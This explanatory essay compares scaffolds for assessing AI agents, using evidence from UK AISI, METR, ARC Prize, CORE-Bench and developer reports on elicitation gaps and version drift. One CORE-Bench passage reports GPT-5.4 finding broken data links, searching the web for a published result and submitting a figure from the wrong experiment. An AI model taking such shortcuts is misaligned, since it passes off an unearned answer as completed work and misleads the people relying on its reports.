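# Which scaffold to use when assessing what an AI agent can do

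## What a scaffold does and what a capability assessment is for

A language model takes in text and returns text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to run a command but cannot run it. An AI agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that makes up for these limits. The scaffold builds the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model requests, manages the record of the work so far, and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known scaffolds for programming.

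Companies, government institutes and independent researchers test agents to find out what they can do, and every such test requires choosing a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, lists what a model alone does not determine: what the agent can observe, which actions it may take, where it stores long-term information, how its work is checked, and how it recovers from a failure. Someone has to decide all of this before a test can start, and the same model can score very differently depending on those decisions.

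Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and runs its tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and distinguishes them from an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out tasks and grades the results. For assessment, it is more useful to define "scaffold" broadly enough to include both the instructions and the loop, because changing either can change a score.

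### One task through the loop

Most agents run some version of a loop in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The loop is named after a research paper, *ReAct* (2022), whose models answered questions and checked claims using a Wikipedia interface. They did better than models that acted without reasoning first.

In an invented example, an agent must repair a small Python program that converts dates between formats but mishandles leap years. The repair must make the program's tests pass. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model replies with a line or two of reasoning and a request to run the tests. The scaffold extracts the request from the reply (called parsing), runs the command on a sealed-off computer, adds the output to the record of the conversation, and sends the whole record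 back to the model. The model next requests the file with the date code, then writes an edit, then runs the tests again. The tests pass, and the model ends the run by calling a tool named "submit".

The scaffold's developer had to decide in advance how each of those steps would go. Two real scaffolds illustrate how much such decisions can differ. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used the first in a study of nine models on 71 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The second is Codex, which Bolin (2026) describes from inside OpenAI in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

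| Decision | UK AISI's test agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A message on the agent's role, then the task | Instructions written for the particular model, permissions, the user's own standing instructions, the working folder, then the request |
| Tools | Python, a command line, two tools for taking programs apart, and "submit" | A command line, a planning list, web search, and whatever the user adds |
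| The model's private reasoning from earlier steps | Dropped | Sent back in encrypted form |
| A reply with no tool call | A standard message asks the model to continue | The turn ends |
| A full context window | The attempt ends | Compaction, then the agent continues |
| Other stopping rules | A correct flag, or 2.5 million tokens | None of this kind; a final message to the user closes the turn |

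The row on replies without a tool call matters because models sometimes say they will run the tests and then don't. The scaffold described in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software Inspect, treats this as an oversight and by default sends the model a message urging it to continue. In Codex, the same reply returns control to the user. That is sensible when a person is there to respond, but in an unattended test it would end the attempt with the date code still broken.

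Small choices in how a scaffold parses a model's output also matter, because a model can choose a command and still get the format wrong. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built a series of agents on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The simplest had to write its actions in a set text format, while a later version used the structured tool calls in OpenAI's interface.

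On longer tasks, a long run of tool outputs will fill the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from there. UK AISI's *Compaction*, also from the Inspect documentation, sets the default trigger at 90% of the window. It applies the term to cruder methods too, such as dropping the oldest messages or clearing all but the three most recent tool results. All of these methods lose information. A summary can omit what the model needs later if it is too short, or soon fill the window again if it is too long.

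Scaffolds also differ in how many attempts they allow. Inspect allows one submission by default, but the assessor can let the agent continue after a wrong answer and submit again. UK AISI's hacking agent could submit any number of flags. Inspect can also resend a request after a content filter stops the model's reply, since a second try sometimes succeeds.

Finally, the token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on one task, and so serves as a measure of the computation it is allowed. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word.) METR gave its agents 500,000 tokens per task, intending at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. But METR counted the full prompt again at every step, so an agent whose record averages 10,000 tokens uses up the budget in about 50 steps. Success rates had nevertheless levelled off by that point, which suggests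 that the budget did not hold down those agents' scores on those tasks.

### The same model, two scores

Suppose the date program comes with a large set of tests. Running them prints 30,000 characters, with a single error message, about 29 February, near the end. Scaffold A passes the model only the first 10,000 characters of any output, without marking the cut. Scaffold B passes it the first 5,000 and the last 5,000, with a line in between stating how much is missing. Everything else is identical, including the model.

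Under scaffold A, the model receives a long column of passing tests, concludes that the program already works, submits it unchanged, and fails. Under scaffold B, it reads the error, finds the faulty line, and passes. Suppose the assessment has 20 such tasks, and A cuts off the crucial line in 8 of them. The model solves none of those 8 under A and 6 under B, and it solves 9 of the other 12 under either scaffold. It therefore scores 9 out of 20 (45%) under A and 15 out of 20 (75%) under B, and both scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

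Real cases look much like this. METR tried an existing implementation of ReAct as a point of comparison, and it performed very poorly until the team added its own handling of long outputs and of commands that run too long. In a forum thread, *Terminal output truncated*, a user of the coding product Cursor reported that after an update the model no longer received the beginning of long outputs, about 85 kilobytes in his case. The reply explained that the team had added a size limit to avoid performance problems. Cursor's version did include a notice of the cut, which a teaching page from the software company Vercel recommends because a model that knows how much is missing can narrow its search or ask for the next portion.

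A different model might have done better under scaffold A by noticing that the output was suspiciously short, saving it to a file and reading the end of the file. So a flaw in a scaffold does not affect every model equally, and it can make one model look better than another for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test. Arize, a vendor of software for monitoring agents, describes a case from a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. A newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model had a habit of limiting the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

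Such effects also occur with working scaffolds, not just broken ones. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 9.5-point gap between two working scaffolds for one Anthropic model, though one example doesn't show the usual size of such effects.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work people do after a model's training to bring out what it can do. Repairing the cut-off output above is a small example. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists others: prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, placing the model in a scaffold, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also counts. Some of this work takes a lot of effort. METR's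 most elaborate agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that an assessment measured and the score that better elicitation would reach with the same model:

elicitation gap = score under better elicitation − measured score

If the assessor in the example had used only scaffold A, the gap would be at least 75 − 45 = 30 percentage points. It could be larger, because nobody has established that scaffold B is the best available. The assessor can measure the score with scaffold A but can only estimate the score with the best available scaffold, and more work on the scaffold may raise that estimate again.

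The size of the gap also depends on who does the "better elicitation" and how long they spend on it. A small team making adjustments for a week and a well-funded laboratory working for a year would find different gaps for the same model. In its guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, METR (2024) aims to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation effort. That is a reasonable standard, though assessors have to judge what counts as "moderate".

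### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A single legitimate run in which an agent solves a task is enough to show that the model can solve it with at least one scaffold. If the agent fails, the assessor learns only that the model did not solve the task with this scaffold on this attempt. People usually want to conclude from a failure that the model would fail with any scaffold somebody might reasonably build, but a single run is far from enough evidence for that.

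A success must be honest to show that the model can do the task. The model may have seen the solution in its training data or made a lucky guess, or the grader may accept wrong answers. If the scaffold's prompt contained the answer, a success would show nothing about the model. An assessor can usually check for these problems by reading the record of the run, which is far easier than ruling out every better scaffold.

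In the hacking study, one of the nine models, which UK AISI calls B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It did so mostly by entering variants of an apology instead of a flag in the "submit" tool, which it called some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A table of pass rates would have counted these refusals as failures at hacking. The institute's researchers concluded that they could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

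METR's guidelines try to make failures more informative by sorting them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The scaffold cuts off the task instructions, say, or the model refuses, or it submits without checking its answer while most of its token budget is left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
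- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand that may do harm elsewhere. How much tool output to cut is one of METR's own examples: cutting can hide an important line, and not cutting can fill the context window.

Under METR's guidelines, assessors correct spurious failures or count them as successes, and let real ones stand if honest efforts on practice tasks have not removed them. This sorting helps but doesn't eliminate the asymmetry, because METR's "real" category includes failures that a better scaffold would remove if someone did the work of building it. METR also grants that the procedure can err in both directions. The result is too low if a fixable weakness never appears as a distinct failure, and too high if assessors excuse a real failure. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation by them and described them as reasoned guesses.

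Heavier elicitation does not settle the matter by itself either. Assessors sometimes fine-tune a model on human demonstrations of a task and take its later failures as proof of inability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that the model might perform better with strategies no human would use, in which case imitating humans would not bring out its best performance.

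Some failures result more from a flaw in the test than from a limit of the agent. Anthropic advises that, with the strongest models, a task no agent passes in a hundred trials is most often broken.

### Four questions that an assessment may answer

How much a misleading failure matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same benchmark score in three incompatible ways: as a fact about a model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about an agent someone may deploy. Safety testing adds a fourth reading.

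A business choosing between two models needs an accurate difference between their scores, even if both scores are too low. A scaffold flaw that lowers both scores by ten points doesn't change their order. The comparison becomes unreliable when the flaw lowers one score more than the other, as in Buleandra's data-analysis test.

To measure how fast the field is moving, an assessor compares scores from different months or years. If both the models and the scaffolds changed in that time, the rise in scores reflects both changes, and someone who wants to know how quickly models improve will have to separate their effects.

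*What will users get?* Users work with the model through a particular product. If that product's scaffold cuts off the error message, the user's program stays broken, even if the model could have repaired it in another scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the only one of their three readings that a single score supports as it stands, because people deploy a model and a scaffold together.

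*Is a dangerous capability within someone's reach?* A government may want to know whether a model could help an attacker break into a power company's network. The attacker can use a different scaffold from the assessor's, and can also fine-tune the model if he has stolen it or its developer has published it. Missing a capability is the more serious error here. The answer also depends on the attacker. UK AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford, so a capability may be within reach of a state's hacking unit but not of an amateur.

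Assessors have three main scaffold options. A minimal scaffold is simple, has few tools, and is the same for every model, with no tuning to any particular model. A production scaffold is the one the developer ships to users with the model, such as Claude Code or Codex. The strongest known elicitation is the best-performing combination of prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation and fine-tuning that the assessor can find or build.

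## The case for a minimal scaffold shared by all models

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general intelligence for AI, has argued for a minimal scaffold in some detail. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the foundation's newest test, a set of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player, human or AI, has to work out by trial and error what the moves do and what counts as winning.

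ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful human needed by the number the agent used, then squaring the result. If the human took 10 moves and the agent 100, the agent gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a level the agent never finishes counts as zero. A score near 100% for a whole game means the agent finished it about as efficiently as people do.

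Every model on the official leaderboard gets the same five-sentence prompt. The model learns from this prompt that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself. ARC Prize provides no tools. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under these conditions.

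### What ARC Prize wants to measure

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. Under that definition, a custom scaffold distorts the measurement, because some of the score comes from the work of the people who wrote the scaffold.

This can happen even when the builders are honest. Someone who has seen the public games can write a scaffold that fits them. To show how far that can go, ARC Prize released a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Someone who knows only the general format can still build in strategies for games of this type, or pick tools that happen to suit them. ARC Prize says such choices raise the score on its test without making the system better at anything else.

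The intended comparison is with a person who walks into a testing centre with no briefing and no equipment. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* extends this to all its tests: every test-taker, human or AI, should face the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. Tools are off by default, and the published settings for each model list any that ARC Prize turns on. ARC Prize later let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

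ARC Prize sees value in work on scaffolds. It keeps a separate leaderboard for custom ones and expects the best general ideas to end up inside the models. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. ARC Prize says outside researchers first added it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. If that pattern holds, results from a minimal scaffold will eventually reflect a good idea, once a developer has built it into a model. Assessors who need to know what people can do with a model today may not be able to wait.

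### The Duke University test

ARC Prize also offers experimental evidence. Before the launch, it paid outside researchers to build scaffolds, including a small team at Duke University. The team's main problem was memory. Each frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so a plain record of past frames soon fills the context window. Their scaffold let the model write Python code to search its history for relevant information.

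The researchers worked with three games, labelled ls20, ft09 and vc33, and their scaffold solved all three in about as many moves as people need. ARC Prize then tried the outside scaffolds on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. The benefit ranged from very large to none. On a variant of a game labelled TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with the Duke scaffold. On another, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold.

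ARC Prize seems right to conclude from the 97.1% score that the model can read the grids and use the controls, so the format of the test does not explain the low scores. It also concludes that gains from a specially engineered scaffold do not carry over to games its builders haven't seen, but the example doesn't fit that claim. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, yet the scaffold carried over almost perfectly to one and not at all to the other. ARC Prize reports results for only these two games and one model, and gives no average over the other games.

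The same team has since published a fuller test, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its simple scaffold writes every move and resulting board to a log file, which the model can search with code. The prompt is about 30 lines long, and nothing in the design is specific to one model. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% over all 25 public games. Adding the log to an ordinary coding agent raised three models' average scores by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points.

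The log also helped in NetHack, an old dungeon game with quite different rules. GPT-5.6's best progress score over five successive attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. This is evidence that a scaffold developed on ARC-AGI-3 can help elsewhere. Models using this design can also make progress on BP35. With a larger allowance of moves, Anthropic's later model Fable 5 averaged 97.4% over the 25 games, counting the better of up to two runs per game. Even if it scored the maximum 100% on the other 24 games, it must have scored at least 35% on BP35 to reach that average.

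These later results also have a weakness, because all 25 games had been public for months and the team could have unintentionally fitted its design to them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of their models came out after the test did. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard for much the same reason. Private games would give better evidence of transfer. A design that ARC Prize likens to the Duke scaffold took first place in the mid-2026 round of its competition, which uses a private set, but that shows only that it did better than the other entries.

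The Duke results support a narrower claim than ARC Prize makes. Scaffolds can generalise, but the same scaffold can add nearly 100 points on one game and nothing on another. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it the scaffold's builders contributed.

### Comparing models across developers and years

Assessors who don't share ARC Prize's view of intelligence may still want a common scaffold to compare models. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, entrants bring their own scaffolds and mostly report their own scores. Scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games range from 5.2% to 100%, and listed costs range from $115 to $18,000. The entries differ in model, scaffold and budget at once, so nobody could use them to rank the models.

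UK AISI's hacking study tested nine models, released by two developers between February 2024 and May 2025, in the same ReAct scaffold. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. Because the scaffold stayed the same, UK AISI could rule out better scaffolding as the cause of the increase.

A common scaffold is also easier for others to rerun. ARC Prize publishes its code, the settings for each model and replays of the games, and *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains how to run the tests at home. Production scaffolds change whenever the developer ships an update, so repeating a test a month later may mean testing a different agent. Even rerunning the same scaffold won't reproduce the score exactly. In tests by Fox and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but 60.1% if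 they counted its best run on each game. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

### Bugs, costs and visible weaknesses

A minimal scaffold is easier to check because it has fewer features that can fail. But it can still go wrong, partly because it also leaves out protections, as METR found with its basic ReAct agent. Someone still has to read the records of its runs.

A minimal scaffold is cheaper to develop because an assessor writes it once and reuses it, rather than spending weeks adapting it to each new model. But it can cost more to run. At the highest effort setting, ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 with its minimal scaffold and $17,332 with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The minimal scaffold also cost more at every other setting, and all these runs went well over the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

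Simple scaffolds can also be cheap to run. The log-file scaffold used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than the strongest specialised scaffolds and scored within two to four points of them. Though simple, it gives the model a good way to look things up. A scaffold that makes the model work out the same things again on every turn takes less time to program but costs more in tokens.

Minimal scaffolds also make a model's weaknesses easier to see. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games require a player to explore an unfamiliar interface, form and test hypotheses, recover from wrong assumptions, and apply what it learned on one level to the next. A custom scaffold can take over some of this work. For example, Symbolica AI's scaffold Arcgentica has a coordinating agent that delegates to four others named Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. A good result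 in Arcgentica therefore doesn't show whether the model would have thought to test its theories if the scaffold hadn't included a Tester.

Researchers could see models' habits in the records from UK AISI's simpler agent. One model kept switching between approaches, another fell into repeating the same tool calls, and a third declared that it had exhausted every option. A scaffold that detected loops or forced a change of plan might have raised the scores and hidden these failures, which are useful to developers deciding what to train next and to researchers studying what models still lack.

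### Minimal scaffolds in use

Few scaffolds are as small as mini-SWE-agent, which Kilian Lieret and Carlos Jimenez published in 2025. It has about 200 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line. That is enough for a lot of programming work, including all of the repair to the date program. Each command starts afresh, so changing folders in one step doesn't affect the next.

Because mini-SWE-agent is small, it is also a good base for experiments. Fox and colleagues ran the open model Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent with and without their log file. On NetHack, the average best score over five attempts was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. They would have had more trouble attributing the difference to the log in a scaffold with a dozen interacting features.

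UK AISI's ReAct agent is a little larger. METR has used both a ReAct agent and its own more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, which splits each step among several calls to the model. An advisor suggests what to do next, actors propose specific actions, and raters score the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. On the date program, the advisor might suggest checking how the code handles century years. One actor might propose printing the relevant function and another might propose rewriting it at once, and the raters would probably score printing it higher. Triframe is general-purpose, but it isn't minimal in the same sense as mini-SWE-agent, because it uses extra computation on every step and makes the model question its proposed actions, which the model may not do on its own.

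METR may use different scaffolds for different models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They use these tasks to fix spurious failures and to choose a scaffold from options that include ReAct, Triframe, and production scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. They then measure the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, with six runs per task.

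ARC Prize and METR both have to worry that people will fit a scaffold to the test. ARC Prize deals with this by allowing no adjustment for individual models, while METR allows some adjustment but keeps the practice tasks separate from the ones that count. METR's approach makes results somewhat less comparable, since two models may end up in different scaffolds, but a model is less likely to fail because of a trivial mismatch with its scaffold. METR's approach also takes longer, with the whole process estimated by METR at one to two weeks or more per model.

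### Objections

Many people will assume that a low score in a minimal scaffold shows the limit of what the model can do. ARC Prize's abstract can give this impression, because it contrasts humans, who can solve all the games, with AI systems, which scored below 1% as of March 2026, and doesn't mention the scaffold. Yet ARC Prize already knew that Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a variant of one game with outside help.

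OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its models, but it is right that a low score alone doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold caused it.

ARC Prize replies that its two scaffolds measure different things, and it now reports and labels scores from both. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the minimal scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions. That is a fair answer for someone ranking models or following their progress towards that goal, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know whether someone could obtain a dangerous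 capability, because the minimal score is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

An untuned scaffold can also suit some models better than others. In UK AISI's study, the models it calls A2, A3 and A4 made a tool call in nearly every message, as they were meant to, while B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of theirs. The reminders to continue used up tokens and cluttered the context window. The institute thinks different wording might have raised these rates. Some of the gap between models may therefore reflect how well one set of instructions suited them. So may some of the improvement over time, since B1, B2 and B3 were the oldest models from their developer.

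There is also more than one way to be minimal. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the log file and varied the tools:

| Tools available | Average score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An assessor could give any of these four versions to every model and truthfully call it simple. But the score differs by 18 points between the smallest and the largest set of tools, and the advice to "use a minimal scaffold" doesn't help the assessor choose among the versions.

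Defenders of a minimal scaffold can answer that every scaffold involves design choices, and that those in a short published program are at least easy to inspect. They can add that a generally capable model should be able to cope with a plain interface, so one that forgets to call its tools has a real weakness. This second argument is persuasive only when the assessor wants to measure general capability. A missed tool call reveals little about how well a model understands network security, for example, and an attacker would reword the prompt to fix it.

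Developers also train their models to work in particular ways. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve it. A scaffold that discards this reasoning runs the models under conditions they weren't trained for, even though it treats every developer's model the same way.

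## The case for the developer's production scaffold

OpenAI made this case most clearly in July 2026, when it recommended that anyone comparing models rely on assessments that retain the model's private reasoning and use compaction. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses both in its products, so it believes these assessments best match real use.

Training matters because a model picks up habits that work in the scaffold it trains in. If it can always look back at its earlier reasoning, training does little to teach it to write its plans down elsewhere. Suppose an agent repairing the date program works out in its private reasoning, at the third step, that the bug affects only century years. In Codex, it still has that conclusion at the tenth step. In a scaffold that drops private reasoning, it has only its commands, their output and any notes it left, so it may have to work out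 the same thing again.

Other developers probably do something similar. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding scaffolds change over time, mentions reports that some Claude and Qwen models were also trained for particular scaffolds.

A simpler argument is that an assessment should reflect real use. People want to know how an agent will help or harm them, and they encounter it with its usual memory and tools. If an assessor removes these, the score describes a different system. However, people also use the same models in other companies' products. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, had 106,700 stars (a rough measure of interest) on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026, while OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, had 61,000.

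OpenAI's advice is also narrower than a recommendation to test every model in its developer's product. For its own experiment with ARC-AGI-3, the company rebuilt ARC Prize's scaffold on a programming interface that supports the two features, rather than using Codex. An assessor could therefore follow the advice with a fairly minimal scaffold. The case for testing the whole product, with its instructions and tools, needs other evidence.

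### The CORE-Bench case

Some of that evidence comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives a paper's code and must install the required software, run the code, and answer questions about the output and figures.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project hosted at Princeton University, included this test to compare models under equal conditions. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports that researchers had tested four or more of its listed models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks it covered. The HAL team built the CORE-Agent scaffold for CORE-Bench so it could swap models without changing anything else.

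In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and confirmed them in a post by Sayash Kapoor, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Carlini had tried four models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
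|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score and roughly halved the cost, from $169 to $87 before any discount for reused text. Opus 4.1 scored nine points lower in Claude Code, but each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so the difference is only four tasks.

Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. To allow for small variations, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three results were identical, the range allowed no variation, so the grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team regraded eight tasks and removed a ninth, which relied on a dataset that is no longer online. These changes raised Claude Code's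 score with Opus 4.5 from 78% to 95.5%, leaving two failures. The leaderboard gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 42% and 78%.

The HAL team had assumed that one scaffold would serve all models about equally well. After this result, it thought this might no longer be true. It considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking outsiders to propose good ones. It also called on AI companies to name the scaffold whenever they publish a score.

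The team thought the cause might be that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Only the first explanation supports the argument from training. If the second is right, the result mostly shows that CORE-Agent had become a poor scaffold, and a better common scaffold might have closed the gap too.

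A later study helps to separate the two. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the benchmark more thoroughly. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from files already in the folder. They then ran three models on the resulting 39 tasks, and this time included OpenCode, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes:

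| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

The gap for Opus 4.5 shrank from 36 points to under 8 (three tasks). Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and missed three in Claude Code. Five of Claude Code's seven failures across the two models were timeouts, so a longer time limit might have narrowed or closed that gap. The Claude runs also differed in their reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its gap was 44 points.

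Most of that 44-point gap probably has little to do with training. GPT-5.4 reached 84.6% in OpenCode, an unrelated scaffold, which closed about three-quarters of the gap, though it ran at a higher reasoning setting. The run records also show defects in CORE-Agent. On one task, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the published result and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 encountered bad links in the same scaffold, but replaced them and solved the task.

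The two rounds still give an assessor who can run only one scaffold per model a reason to choose the one the model's developer maintains, because it is less likely to produce a badly misleading score. The developer's scaffold beat CORE-Agent in five of seven comparisons, once by 44 points, and lost the other two by at most nine points.

### Version drift

Developers change their production scaffolds so often that a published score may be for an agent that no longer exists. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source coding scaffolds up to February 2026. Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and OpenCode averaged 18.0. VS Code, a long-established code editor, averaged 0.8.

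These counts appear to include test builds that few people install. The study counts 288 releases of Alibaba's scaffold Qwen Code in 201 days, but fewer than 50 seem to have been regular releases, or one to two a week. Even at that rate, an assessment could be out of date before the write-up is finished.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the effect of updates by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model. They tested each release twice on 50 real bug reports. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest versions had the best result. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor, published a day earlier, but solved the same share of tasks.

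The 16-point range overstates how much the updates mattered. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about one task in eight. By a rough calculation, that much randomness would produce a spread of around 10 points among 35 identical releases. The study also covers only one scaffold and one mid-sized open model, and it leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish the source code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three separate changes to Claude Code in March and April caused problems for different users at different times. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April because, together with other changes to the prompt, it made the agent worse at programming. A test run on 18 April would therefore have measured a version of Claude Code that was in use for only four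 days.

Another change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a bug made the scaffold keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. OpenAI warns evaluators about much the same loss of memory, but here the production scaffold caused it. An automated assessment would probably have missed the bug, since few test runs sit idle for an hour. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either. An assessor who uses the production scaffold may therefore still miss problems that users encounter.

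Defenders of production scaffolds can reply that assessors should record the exact version and keep a copy. The data company Snorkel AI records versions on a leaderboard for coding agents, which lists entries such as Claude Code 2.1.280 and Codex 0.153.3 along with the reasoning setting. Recording the version makes it clear which agent a score belongs to and lets others repeat the test for as long as the old version still works with the developer's servers. Defenders can also say that updates are part of what customers get, so a business choosing a product should want a recent test of the current version.

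The reply is weaker when someone wants to measure progress over several years. According to a transcript Willison published in July 2026, Anthropic had recently cut Claude Code's general instructions by 80%. If a new model does better in the new version than an old model did in the old one, the assessor can't tell from the version numbers how much of the gain came from the model. The assessor would have to run both models in the same version, and that version may suit one of them better.

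### Hidden parts, interested developers and absent users

Outsiders can inspect Codex's code but not Claude Code's. They can see some of Claude Code's instructions while it runs. The blog post *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the visible instructions in two versions and finds mostly small edits. But an assessor who gets a surprising score with Claude Code can't search the full program for the cause, or check whether it contains advice that happens to fit the test.

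A score is harder to explain when the scaffold's code is hidden, but it is still a valid measurement of the product. Assessors can also learn a lot from what the agent does. Nadgir and colleagues had no access to Claude Code's source, but they could read its run records, which showed that Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from text printed by the papers' unmodified code and only 3% from looking at the figures. In CORE-Agent, the same model looked at figures about ten times as often. This evidence may be enough for a customer, but a researcher who wants to know which feature of the scaffold caused the difference needs a scaffold whose code he can read and change.

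A good score also brings a developer sales and reputation, and because the developer controls both the model and the scaffold, it could adjust either to a well-known test. The HAL team points out that a developer can fine-tune its models for its own scaffold, which outside scaffold builders can't do. If assessors always test models in their developers' products, they reward companies for making models that work less well elsewhere.

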